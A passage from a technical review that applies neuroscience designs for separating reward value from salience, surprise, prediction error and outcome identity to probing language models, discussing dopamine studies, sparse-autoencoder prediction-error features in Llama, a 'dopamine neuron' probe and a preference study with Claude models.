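Contrasting a single pair of emotions is riskier still. A direction from sadness to joy runs from bad to good, but also from calm to excited. Using four emotions avoids this problem. Joy and contentment are pleasant, fear and sadness are unpleasant, and each pair has one excited and one calm member. The average of the pleasant pair minus the average of the unpleasant pair gives a valence direction in which arousal roughly cancels out. The average of joy and fear minus the average of contentment and sadness gives an arousal direction in which valence roughly cancels out. Arousal can't simply replace distance from neutral, because sadness is very unpleasant but low in arousal.

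In one test, Anthropic's researchers told the model that the user had taken Tylenol for back pain, and raised the stated dose from safe to dangerous. According to Williams, the emotion vectors shifted along the valence axis as the dose increased. The test varied the size of a loss but didn't include a matching range of gains. A higher dose is both worse and more important, so we can't tell from this test which of the two moved the vectors.

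In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) compared sets of prompts in which a user reported being accepted to a PhD programme, being rejected or, as a neutral case, only receiving an email about it. Venkatesh scored three small models on how strongly they favoured a list of next words such as "congratulations" and "thrilled" over a second list. Good news raised the score above that of the neutral prompt in 79 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and bad news lowered it in 86 to 95 per cent. A pure salience signal would have moved the score in the same direction for good and bad news.

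The second list of words weakens the result. Most of them are flat, such as "okay", "noted" and "fine", and only "sorry" clearly fits bad news, so a low score may mean a dull reply as easily as a sad one. Venkatesh also reports how often the score rose for the good version and fell for the bad version of the same prompt, which was 69, 80 and 85 per cent in the three models. This test adds little to the separate results, because the figures match the product of each model's two success rates (0.79 × 0.88 = 0.70 for the weakest model).

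Venkatesh found that copying hidden states from the good-news run into the neutral run had its largest effect 53 to 66 per cent of the way through the network, while copying them from the bad-news run had its largest effect at 14 to 27 per cent. A single signed axis would not obviously produce this difference. The difference fits better with separate processing of good and bad, like neurons that respond to rewards or to punishments but not both. Venkatesh also suggests a simpler explanation, that early layers can pick up distinctive words like "rejected". Prompts that convey the bad news without such words would help to decide between the two explanations.

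### How well the design carries over

The same arithmetic applies to language models. They are easier to study than monkeys in one respect, because a researcher can match thousands of prompts on everything except the outcome. How much extra work the design takes depends on what the probe is meant to decode.

Probes of preference are the easiest to test this way, because the utilities already fall on both sides of an estimated zero. A researcher could fit such a probe on the positive experiences alone and check how it ranks the negative ones, without collecting new preferences. Probes of expected success need new material that attaches penalties of several sizes to questions the model gets right about half the time. Reward-model scores have no neutral point, so salience can't be defined as distance from zero until the researcher picks a reference reply to serve as zero.

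Language models have no ready counterpart to gaze, which provides an independent measure of salience in monkeys. Without one, passing the test with gains and losses shows only that a probe's output is signed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may be decoding salience, or the losses may never have mattered to the model.

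## Separating value from surprise and prediction error

A signed output may reflect reward prediction error rather than value, since both can be positive or negative. An unexpected reward is good, surprising and better than expected. Suppose an agent wins 5 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. A win has a value of 5, carries 3.32 bits of surprise and produces a prediction error of +4.5. No win has a value of 0, carries 0.15 bits and produces an error of −0.5. Any signal that is higher for wins correlates perfectly with all three quantities, because there are only two outcomes and all three quantities are also higher for wins.

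If the agent instead wins nine times in ten, failing to win is the surprising event, so a surprise signal is higher for the worse outcome. An experiment therefore needs both good and bad outcomes to be likely in some trials and unlikely in others.

### Crossing sign with probability

The table shows how each kind of signal would respond when the prize arrives in a lottery with two prizes, +5 and −5 points, as the odds vary. The signed error is the reward prediction error.

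| Prize | Its probability | Points expected | Value | Signed error | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.25 | −2.5 | +5 | +7.5 | 2.00 |
| +5 | 0.50 | 0 | +5 | +5 | 1.00 |
| +5 | 0.75 | +2.5 | +5 | +2.5 | 0.42 |
| +5 | 1 | +5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.25 | +2.5 | −5 | −7.5 | 2.00 |
| −5 | 0.50 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 0.75 | −2.5 | −5 | −2.5 | 0.42 |
| −5 | 1 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

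The value of a prize doesn't depend on the odds. As the prize becomes more likely, surprise falls equally for wins and losses, while the signed error moves towards zero, falling for wins and rising for losses. Salience, measured as distance from neutral, is 5 in every row, so it can't explain any of these differences.

Across the eight rows, surprise is uncorrelated with both value and signed error. Value and signed error still correlate at 0.80, because wins here are never worse than expected and losses are never better. A signal that correlates with prediction error at 0.80 may therefore be a value signal. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to examine wins and losses separately, because value is constant within each group but the error varies.

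The design also needs wins and losses to be equally surprising on average. If a language model solves 90 per cent of a benchmark, its failures are more surprising than its successes, so a pure surprise signal would look like a value signal with the sign reversed.

### Three axioms for any prediction error

Researchers usually test for prediction errors by computing them with a learning model and regressing the brain signal on them. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (2026) gives two reasons to avoid this method. Brain signals can depend on the error in a strongly non-linear way, and different learning models produce highly correlated but not identical error estimates. A poor fit might then mean only that the researcher chose the wrong model.

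The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean looked for properties that every reward prediction error must have, whatever the learning rule. The signal must rise with the reward obtained, fall with the reward expected, and take one fixed value whenever the two are equal. Caplin (2010), in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, sets out three axioms that follow from this:

1. If one prize gives a higher signal than another in one lottery, it does so in every lottery that can produce both.
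2. If one lottery gives a higher signal than another for one prize, it does so for every prize that both can produce.
3. A prize that the agent was certain to get gives the same signal, whichever prize it is.

| Signal | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Value of the prize | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Surprise | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |

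Value violates the third axiom because a value signal is +5 for a certain +5 and −5 for a certain −5. Surprise violates the first because a win is more surprising than a loss when the chance of winning is 0.25, but less surprising when it is 0.75. Surprise also violates the second because a lower chance of winning makes a win more surprising and a loss less surprising.

When there are only two prizes, Caplin shows that the axioms are sufficient as well as necessary, so any signal that satisfies them fits some prediction-error model. Even a signal that never changes satisfies all three axioms, as does a prediction error with its sign reversed, so a researcher also has to check that the signal is higher for the prize the agent prefers.

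*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* uses a stricter version of the axiomatic test for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The signal must change with probability among both wins and losses, with slopes of opposite sign. This rules out a signal that is +1 for anything better than expected, −1 for anything worse and 0 for anything certain, which would satisfy the three axioms without encoding the size of the error.

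### The region that failed

*Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) applied the axioms to data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms, but activity in the anterior insula did not. No reward prediction error model can therefore account for the insula activity, whatever its parameters. Further analysis suggested the anterior insula might encode something related to the salience of the outcome. This fits the experiment with money, faces and shocks, in which the same region had a U-shaped response to value.

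Another unsigned quantity, the risk prediction error, could also be involved. It is the squared prediction error minus the squared error the agent should have expected. In the lottery above, an outcome with probability 0.25 has a squared error of 56.25, against an expected 18.75, so its risk prediction error is +37.5 whether it is a win or a loss. Caltech's *When Does the Brain Process Reward and Risk?* describes earlier scanning work that linked the anterior insula to risk and uncertainty. Failing the axioms rules out a reward prediction error but doesn't identify what the region encodes instead.

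A failure is also stronger evidence than a pass, because the third axiom says that two signals are equal, and noisy data can easily hide a real difference. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy learning theory validated 20 years later* recounts a related case from electroencephalography, which records electrical activity at the scalp. In 2002 the cognitive neuroscientist Holroyd proposed that the brain responds more strongly to a good or bad result the more unexpected it is. Holroyd's group told participants the odds of finding a 10-cent reward among four options, but handed out the rewards at random. They found no effect of the stated odds on the response to a missing reward. A much later replication did find one, and Holroyd attributes the original null result to low statistical power.

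### A verdict without a value

When a task has only one size of win and one size of loss, a signal can also track only whether the outcome was rewarding or punishing. Jessup and O'Doherty (2014), in *Distinguishing informational from value-related encoding of rewarding and punishing outcomes*, call this informational coding. Such a signal does not vary with how large the outcome is or how good or bad it feels. They found informational signals for both rewarding and punishing feedback in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior insula, while value signals in the same areas seemed to respond only to punishing feedback.

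Adding a second prize size separates a value signal from a verdict signal. With prizes of +5, +1, −1 and −5, a value signal has four different levels and a verdict signal has two. The signals still correlate at 0.83 across all four prizes, so the useful comparison is again between +5 and +1, or between −1 and −5. Training a probe on answers marked only right or wrong does not require it to distinguish the prizes in either pair.

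### The two parts of a dopamine response

Timing is a further problem because the same cell can carry an unsigned signal at one moment and a signed one shortly afterwards. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, recorded both signals in two monkeys that bid for juice. On each trial, an abstract picture announced one of three amounts of juice, and the monkey moved a lever to bid some of its 1.2 ml of water. A computer then made a random bid. If the monkey's bid was at least as high, it got the juice and gave up water equal to the computer's bid. Otherwise it kept all its water and got no juice.

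Under these rules, the monkey does best by bidding what the juice is worth to it. Suppose that is 0.6 ml of water. If the monkey bids 0.9 ml and the computer bids 0.8 ml, the monkey gives up 0.8 ml for juice worth 0.6 ml. If it bids 0.3 ml and the computer bids 0.4 ml, it misses the chance to get the juice for 0.4 ml. The bid therefore measures the juice's value to the monkey on that trial, and this value varied even when the amount of juice did not.

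Many dopamine neurons responded to the picture in two stages. A brief early burst probably reflected detection of the picture and had no consistent relation to the juice or the bid. The later response, from about 180 to 350 milliseconds after the picture appeared, rose for the largest amount of juice, dipped slightly for the middle amount and dipped more for the smallest. Of the 268 dopamine neurons in the two animals, 148 had a later response that varied with the reward cues, and 73 had one that varied with the bids. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about 13. Few of these 73 neurons varied with any measure of the arm movement that made the bid. The researchers could predict the bids accurately from as few as 20 dopamine neurons.

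An analysis that averaged both stages together could miss the prediction error entirely. Suppose the early burst equals the size of the error and the later response equals the signed error. For wins in the lottery above, the sum is 15, 10, 5 and 0 as the win becomes more likely. For losses, the two parts always cancel to 0. The cell would seem to respond only to gains, and its summed response would violate the second axiom, even though its later response exactly matches the prediction error.

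The unsigned signal doesn't always come first. Caltech reports that in electrode recordings from patients, the reward prediction error appeared before the risk prediction error. Researchers therefore have to measure each stage separately. In a language model, that means reading the hidden state in several layers, at both the outcome token and later tokens, instead of averaging across them.

### What dopamine signals

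Neuroscientists still disagree about whether dopamine signals prediction error. Neuroscientist Erin Calipari's group has proposed a rival account in which dopamine tracks perceived salience, or how strongly an event stands out to the animal, so a rare shock should raise dopamine as a rare reward does. Calipari told The Transmitter that nothing was wrong with the original data, but that better tools have changed how to interpret them. According to the same article, researchers who want to discard the prediction-error account point to newer findings it can't explain, while those who want to revise it reply that the alternatives can't explain the older ones.

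The auction task doesn't distinguish between these accounts because all three pictures predicted juice, so the picture that predicted more juice was probably more salient as well as more valuable. Separating value from salience would require bids to avoid something unpleasant.

A second rival theory is that dopamine signals causal relevance. In Vijay Namboodiri's model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine neurons signal whether a meaningful event, such as a reward, is causally related to something that happened recently. Unlike an ordinary forecast, this inference runs backward from the event. Suppose a tone sounds 10 times and juice follows it 5 times, but the animal gets juice 50 times in all. The probability that juice follows the tone is 0.5, but the probability that the tone came before the juice is only 0.1.

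*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes circuit evidence for the prediction-error account, which Naoshige Uchida's group posted in October 2025. The group paired an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine axons in mice, rather than with a natural reward, which would have activated many other parts of the brain. As the mice learned, D1 medium spiny neurons, a class of cells in the striatum, responded more to the odour. When the researchers stimulated these cells, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then fell silent. This delayed inhibition in effect subtracts the recent signal from the current one, which is roughly what the term γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) in the prediction error requires. The same response appeared in mice that had learned nothing, so the circuit seems to exist before training.

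Namboodiri replied that the results do not entirely rule out ANCCR, because that model also involves a difference in value between the present state and the previous one. The circuit shows that the brain can do this subtraction, which both theories require. The researchers measured changes in the mice's facial expressions, but Kauê Costa, who was not involved, would like to see the stimulation change their choices. Costa also noted that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed.

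Two further findings complicate any theory that gives dopamine a single function. Experiments in rats and people suggest that dopamine also responds to unexpected features of a reward that leave its value unchanged, such as a different but equally pleasant flavour. *Phasic Dopamine Drives Conditioned Responding Beyond Its Role in Learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that brief dopamine signals can affect what an animal does now as well as what it learns for later. Because it is still unclear what biological dopamine neurons encode, calling part of a language model a "dopamine neuron" does not establish what that part encodes.

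### Prediction errors in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. An autoencoder learns its features by reconstructing the hidden states, without reward labels. This is an advantage over a probe, which is trained on the quantity it is supposed to find. The researchers then looked for features that matched the prediction errors (also called temporal-difference errors) of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm.

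In the first of their three tasks, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, and then chose again to earn points. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with random choices in the first seven rounds so that it would sample the options enough. Q-learning described its choices better than a version that counted only immediate points. The best-matching feature, in layer 34 of 80, correlated with the algorithm's prediction errors at 0.58. Its activation also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the effects of the actions partway through a run.

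In the second task, Llama read the moves and rewards of 50 Q-learning agents crossing a 5 × 5 grid to reach a goal, and had to predict their next moves. Several features in the second half of the network correlated with the agents' prediction errors at 0.75 or more. In both tasks, setting such features to zero made Llama perform worse, while zeroing features that correlated weakly with prediction errors had little effect.

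The researchers also tested simpler explanations of how Llama predicted the moves. Llama did worse when they replaced the true rewards with random ones, so it was not merely memorising sequences of moves. A reviewer suggested that Llama might be repeating the actions from the best round so far. On a larger 7 × 7 grid with random starting points, this rule did no better than chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves.

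These controls support the claim that Llama uses rewards to predict actions, but they don't establish that its features encode signed errors. In the ±5 lottery, a signal that encodes only the value of the prize correlates with the signed error at 0.80. The autoencoder's features can't go below zero, and a feature that follows positive errors but stays at zero for negative ones would correlate with the signed error at 0.86 in that lottery. These figures don't apply directly to the grid and the fruit task, which have different statistics, but they show that correlations of 0.58 or 0.75 could have several explanations.

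The grid also confounds sign with rarity. Reaching the goal earned +1 and every other step earned −1, so the only positive reward in each round was also the rare one. In a control experiment, Demircan and colleagues swapped the plus and minus signs, and Llama's predictions worsened less than when they removed the rewards altogether. Part of the rewards' benefit may therefore have come from marking the goal as different, whatever the sign.

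They compared prediction error with surprise only in the third task, which had no rewards. Llama read a random walk among 15 words, arranged as a network of three clusters, and predicted the next word. The prediction error was about how often the walk would visit each word in future. The best features correlated with these errors at 0.60 on average, and with surprise at only 0.18. This is good evidence that, in this task, the features respond to more than an unlikely next word. But each word had four equally likely successors, so once Llama had learned the network, every step carried about 2 bits of surprise, and the comparison had to rely on a separate surprise score for each word. More importantly, a prediction error about words has no good or bad direction, so this result can't show that the features in the other two tasks are free of surprise.

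Most of the analyses gave similar results in two more models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both did worse than Llama on the fruit task, but their features matched the prediction errors about as well as Llama's did. The match therefore doesn't seem to depend on how well a model learns from rewards.

### The "dopamine neuron" probe

Xu and colleagues trained a probe to find what they call "dopamine neurons" in models solving mathematics problems. They trained it to predict each paragraph's error, which is the change in expected success that they estimated from rollouts. They say the name describes an analogy in function, not a biological correspondence.

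The researchers rescaled each entry of the hidden states using its mean and spread over the whole response, then averaged it over the tokens of each paragraph. The rescaling removes anything that stays constant throughout a response, including much of the question's difficulty. However, it uses later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the input for a paragraph depends partly on text the model had not yet written. The averaging can merge an early reaction to an odd token with a later evaluation of the step, as it can with dopamine neurons.

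The researchers trained and evaluated only on paragraphs that changed expected success by more than 0.3, to focus on steps where the chance of success really changed. Some filter makes sense because rollouts are noisy. With 10 rollouts per estimate, for example, a paragraph that leaves the true probability of success at 0.5 would still appear to change it by more than 0.3 about 12 per cent of the time.

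The filter has a side effect because expected success must stay between 0 and 1. A paragraph can raise expected success by more than 0.3 only if the value started below 0.7, and lower it by more than 0.3 only if the value started above 0.3. Suppose expected success starts at 0.8 for half of the paragraphs and at 0.2 for the other half, and each paragraph settles the result.

| Expected success before | After | Error | How often | Kept by the filter |
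|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | 80% | No |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 20% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | 20% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 80% | No |

Before filtering, the average error is zero from either starting point, so the earlier expectation doesn't predict the sign of the error. After filtering, every paragraph that started at 0.8 has a negative error and every paragraph that started at 0.2 has a positive one. A probe that decoded only the earlier expectation would then score perfectly without detecting any error. Real paragraphs are less extreme. The rescaling helps with differences between questions, but it doesn't remove the effect of expectations that change during a solution.

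The filter also discards steps that went as expected, where the error is near zero. The third axiom concerns these steps, but the probe wasn't trained on them, and the evaluation doesn't report the probe's outputs for them.

Even with the filter, the probe's predictions are weak. For the smaller Qwen model on MATH500, a set of competition problems, predicted and estimated errors had an average rank correlation, which compares only their order, of 0.281 across all layers and three training runs. If gains and losses were equally common, a probe that got every sign right but gave no information about size would reach about 0.87. The best layers must exceed the average, but an average of 0.281 means the probe is far from predicting the error precisely. The chosen threshold gave the highest correlation, compared with 0.152 at a threshold of 0.1, 0.267 at 0.2 and 0.193 at 0.4.

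The paper also plots a single entry, number 1517 in layer 5, over a few example solutions. The entry peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when the model makes a mistake. An unsigned surprise signal would peak in both cases, so these examples suggest that the entry tracks a signed error. A tally over all large errors would be more convincing than a few examples.

The practical test gave clearer results. At each paragraph break, the model produced four candidate continuations, and the probe chose the one with the highest predicted error. This method averaged 72.3 per cent accuracy on MATH500 across three models. The baseline with the highest average, 67.3 per cent, asked the model for the probability that a candidate was correct.

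| Method | Smaller Qwen | Larger Qwen | Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of candidate | 77.3 | 74.8 | 46.3 | 66.1 |
| Highest mean token log-probability | 72.2 | 78.7 | 41.7 | 64.2 |
| Majority vote over full answers | 64.8 | 76.0 | 54.2 | 65.0 |
| Model's own estimate of correctness | 78.7 | 76.0 | 47.2 | 67.3 |
| "Dopamine neuron" probe | 79.6 | 82.7 | 54.6 | 72.3 |

The probe's lead is as large as 5 points partly because a different baseline does best for each model. Against each model's strongest baseline, the probe leads by 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points, and the two small leads could easily be noise on a benchmark of 500 problems. The probe's advantage is that it was never worse than the alternatives, and the version trained on MATH500 also came first with Llama on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

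Xu and colleagues did not regress out token surprise. Their closest check is a baseline that picks the candidate with the highest mean log-probability, which is the least surprising one. This baseline did slightly worse than random choice, so a preference for unsurprising text can't explain the probe's success in the search. Surprise could still explain part of the correlation of 0.281, because a probe may combine it with other information.

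Their own theoretical motivation makes this omission more serious. For an ideal policy in a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, the log-probability of an action is

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of the state, and τ is a constant called the temperature. When a language model adds a token, the next state is certain, so before the final reward Q is just the value of the text with the token added. Without discounting, the bracket is then the prediction error. In this ideal case a token's surprise, in natural units, is the prediction error divided by τ with its sign reversed, and regressing one out would leave nothing of the other. Real models only approximate this, but it means that a model's own tokens are poor material for separating surprise from error. The outcomes should come from outside the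 model.

### An axiomatic test for a language model

The ±5 lottery can be written as a prompt with arbitrary symbols, as before, using a square for +5 and a circle for −5, or the reverse. The prompt states the odds, reveals one symbol, and then continues with the same neutral sentence every time. The researcher records the probe's output at the symbol and at the end of the sentence. Win probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 produce the eight rows of the first table.

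Before running the test, the researcher needs to confirm that the model chooses lotteries with better odds and that the probabilities it gives the two symbols follow the stated odds. If it gives the square a probability of 50% whatever the prompt says, it gives the outcomes meant to be surprising the same probability as the others.

The analysis compares the output for wins and losses at each of the three uncertain odds. It then checks how the output changes with the odds. The output for a win should fall as the win becomes more likely, and the output for a loss should rise as the loss becomes more likely. For the third axiom, "no significant difference" is a poor criterion because a test with few prompts can miss a real difference, while one with thousands can detect a trivial one. The researcher should instead fix a tolerance in advance, such as a tenth of the gap in output between wins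 and losses at even odds, and show that the outputs for the two certain prizes differ by less than that. Testing prizes of +1 and −1 would then show whether the output follows the size of the prize or only the verdict.

Language models also allow a control that would be laborious with monkeys. Suppose wins and losses are equally likely, but a square announces 90 per cent of the wins and a triangle the other 10 per cent. Both symbols mean +5 and produce a prediction error of +5. The square has a probability of 0.45, which gives 1.15 bits of surprise, while the triangle has a probability of 0.05, which gives 4.32 bits. If the probe's output differs between the common and the rare symbol, and still does when the two symbols swap roles, the probe responds to token surprise. If the output doesn't differ, token surprise can't explain how it changes with the odds.

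Xu and colleagues' probe reads paragraphs of worked mathematics, so it may not work on a lottery. A fairer test would use problems that the model solves about 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the time, and add a short paragraph after each solution revealing whether the answer was right. Rollouts would provide the expected success rate, but they measure how often the model succeeds, not how often it expects to. If the model is overconfident, a failure that is likely according to the rollouts may still surprise it. The lottery avoids this difficulty.

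This design transfers best of the neuroeconomic designs so far. Neuroscientists have to infer surprise from a learning model, but a language model provides the probability of every token, and a prompt can vary the chance of a reward separately from the chance of the word that announces it. It remains difficult to establish what reward the model itself predicts. Llama's features are the more promising candidates for a genuine prediction error, because the autoencoder found them without reward labels and the researchers tested several simpler explanations of the model's behaviour. The "dopamine neuron" probe is useful for choosing between partial solutions, but because of its filter and the lack of a control for surprise, it is unclear whether it decodes an error, an earlier prediction of reward, or both.

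## Separating value from the outcome's identity, the action and the choice

In the ±5 lottery, every prize came in points, and the model didn't have to choose anything to win it. With most rewards, value varies along with the outcome's identity, the action or the choice. A monkey that picks grape juice over apple juice gets the juice it prefers, but it also tastes something different, makes a decision and looks left or right. A cell could encode any of these. If a model prefers writing poems to fixing code and the poem is always option A, a probe may detect only the topic or the letter.

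### An exchange rate between juices

In 2006, the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad separated value from taste by having monkeys choose between juices in varying amounts. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that generally prefers grape juice but takes apple juice if there is enough of it. If the monkey chooses each half the time when offered one unit of grape or three of apple, a unit of grape is worth three units of apple to it. Every offer then has a value in units of apple, whichever juice it contains.

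Choices are noisy, so researchers estimate this indifference point from many trials. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, fitted the curve

P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A))

where q_A and q_B are the amounts of the preferred juice and the other one, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when q_B/q_A = exp(−a₀/a₁). If a₀ = −2.2 and a₁ = 2, the exchange rate is 3. The monkey then takes juice B 1 per cent of the time when the amounts are equal, 21 per cent when there is twice as much of it, and 92 per cent when there is six times as much.

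Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared these values with the firing of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex. They found three types of cell, which Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) describe in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*. Offer-value cells encode the value of one particular juice on offer, even when the monkey takes the other. Chosen-value cells encode the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. Taste cells encode only which juice it takes.

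| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value, apple | Offer value, grape | Chosen value | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 1 apple | Grape | 1 | 3 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | Apple | 6 | 3 | 6 | Apple |
| 2 grape or 1 apple | Grape | 1 | 6 | 6 | Grape |
| 2 grape or 10 apple | Apple | 10 | 6 | 10 | Apple |

The critical comparison is between six units of apple and two of grape. A cell that encoded taste or amount would respond differently to them, but the Harvard Gazette reports that one group of cells fired at the same rate for both.

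The same test works for any two options that an animal likes equally. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) offered monkeys bundles of two juices. They found a signal that was the same for equally liked bundles with different mixes of juice, while other cells coded the two juices separately. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* applies the test to risk, where a value cell should respond equally to a gamble and to a safe amount that the monkey chooses as often as the gamble.

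Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that a cell's response to one juice doesn't depend on which other juice the monkey could have had, which they call menu invariance. But the cells adapt to the range of values on offer. The same range of firing rates might cover values from 0 to 3 in one session and from 0 to 10 in another, so equal firing implies equal value only within one context. Full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. If a language model's hidden states adapt in the same way, a probe fitted to prizes of 1 to 3 points could fail on prizes of 100 to 300 points even though it reads value.

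### Putting prices on a model's preferences

A researcher can find a language model's exchange rate between two tasks by offering it one point for writing a poem or q points for fixing some code, and raising q until the model takes each offer half the time. A preference probe should then give the same output for both offers, although they differ in topic and points.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested how prices change what models do. They let three Claude models from 2025 move between four virtual rooms, each with 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on topics the model had earlier said it would like to discuss. Another had coding problems, a third had repetitive tasks, and the last had criticism and belittling remarks. The researchers shuffled the rooms in every session so that a habit of entering room 1 would not be mistaken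 for a preference for its contents.

Each model played ten sessions under each of three conditions. In the first, all rooms were free. In the second, once the model had read four letters, entry cost 20 coins for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism, and the model received 200 coins to spend. In the third, entry paid the model 2, 10 or 20 coins, with criticism paying most. The table gives the share of letters each model read on its favourite topics and in the criticism room, calculated from the average counts.

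| Model | Free entry: favourite / criticism | Entry costs coins | Entry pays coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 43% / 19% | 36% / 24% | 33% / 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 13% | 28% / 26% | 25% / 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% / 24% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 49% |

Opus 4 preferred the same room throughout, even when entry cost ten times as much as the criticism room. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when entry was free, but payment reversed it. Sonnet 3.7 had almost no preference initially, and its choices followed the payments but not the costs.

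These figures don't give an exchange rate, because each condition had a single price list. Finding an indifference point would require raising the price of the favourite room in steps until the model stopped entering. Models also earned coins for entering a room, whether or not they read a letter. Sonnet 3.7 collected about 1,150 coins in ten minutes, the equivalent of nearly 60 entries to the best-paid room, but read only about six letters there. The first four letters came before any prices, which dilutes the prices' effect in sessions of 10 to 17 letters. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for, and that Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left.

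### Making one outcome worth less

Indifference points show whether a signal agrees with an animal's preferences at one time. Devaluation changes a preference to test whether the signal changes too. The experimenter lets the animal eat one food until it no longer wants any, then presents the cue for that food again, which should reduce the signal only if it encodes value.

The drop has to be specific to that food, because a full animal may also be sleepy or less motivated in general. Suppose a cell fires 10 times a second for each of two food cues before the meal. After the meal, it fires 4 times a second for the cue of the food the animal ate and 9 times a second for the other cue. The specific effect of devaluation is (10 − 4) − (10 − 9) = 5 spikes a second.

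Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, applied this to bundles of two rewards, one of which lost its appeal faster than the other as the monkeys drank. Responses in the orbitofrontal cortex changed in line with the loss of value. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* describes how, as the session went on, the monkey gave up less and less of the reward it still wanted for one unit of the other. Bundles that had produced increasing responses before satiety no longer did so.

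Brain damage provides causal evidence. In the experiments that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review, satiety had much less effect on animals' choices after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. The deficit consistently followed damage to its central part, but not to its medial part, several other prefrontal areas or the hippocampus. Damage to the amygdala also affected these choices. Animals with central orbitofrontal damage still became full and had basic food preferences, so they seem to have lost the ability to let a changed value guide a choice.

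### Changing a price in the text

A prompt can devalue an outcome with a sentence such as "Green tokens now buy nothing," but this changes the text as well as the value. A meal devalues food for an animal without changing the cue light, whereas a model learns of the devaluation by reading words. A probe may therefore respond to the word "nothing" rather than to the loss of value.

Mirrored prompts remove much of this problem. In one version, green tokens buy nothing and blue tokens buy a prize, and the other version swaps the colours. Both then continue with "You draw a green token", and the researcher reads the hidden state at the last word. The token's value differs between the two versions, although they contain exactly the same words. Reversing the order of the two clauses in each version's rule gives four prompts, across which the token's value no longer depends on which colour the rule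 mentions last.

The word "nothing" still appears next to "green" in the prompts where green is worthless. An indirect version separates the two words by first stating that the Mill Street shop takes green tokens and the Bridge Street shop takes blue ones, and later stating that one of the shops has closed. As a further control, the tokens can stand for debts and the shops for debt collectors. News that a collector has closed then raises the value of its token, so the probe can't succeed by treating "closed" as bad.

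The green token has to appear again after the new price, just as an experimenter shows an animal the cue again after the meal. In the standard design, a language model computes each token's hidden state from only that token and earlier ones, so the new price can't change the hidden state of a green token that came before it, whatever the model represents.

A reversal swaps the values of two symbols, which can be shapes, words or emoji. If a square is worth 5 points and a circle 0, a reversal makes the square worth 0 and the circle 5. The average reward stays at 2.5, whereas devaluing only the square would lower the average to 0 and make the whole situation worse. Without noise, a probe trained before the reversal to rank the square above the circle should rank the circle higher afterwards if it decodes value. If it decodes identity, it will still rank the square higher, giving an AUROC of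 0 on the new values.

Whether the model reads the new rule or discovers it from feedback also matters. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex impaired choices after devaluation but did not impair reversal learning. An animal may therefore be able to relearn from experience which object is rewarded, yet fail to use a changed value immediately. A researcher who tests a model only on reversals learned over many rounds could miss this distinction.

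A researcher can instead keep the prompt identical and fine-tune the model until it stops choosing the green token. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the hidden states may shift for reasons unrelated to value, and a probe trained beforehand may stop working. Comparing the devalued token with one that kept its value helps detect this.

### A new flavour at the same value

Another approach is to change the outcome's identity while holding its value constant. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) did this with thirsty rats and flavoured milk in *Orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to ‘valueless’ Pavlovian cues during unblocking*. Their design builds on blocking, in which animals learn little about a cue added alongside one that already predicts the reward, because the reward is no surprise. Changing the reward "unblocks" learning about the added cue.

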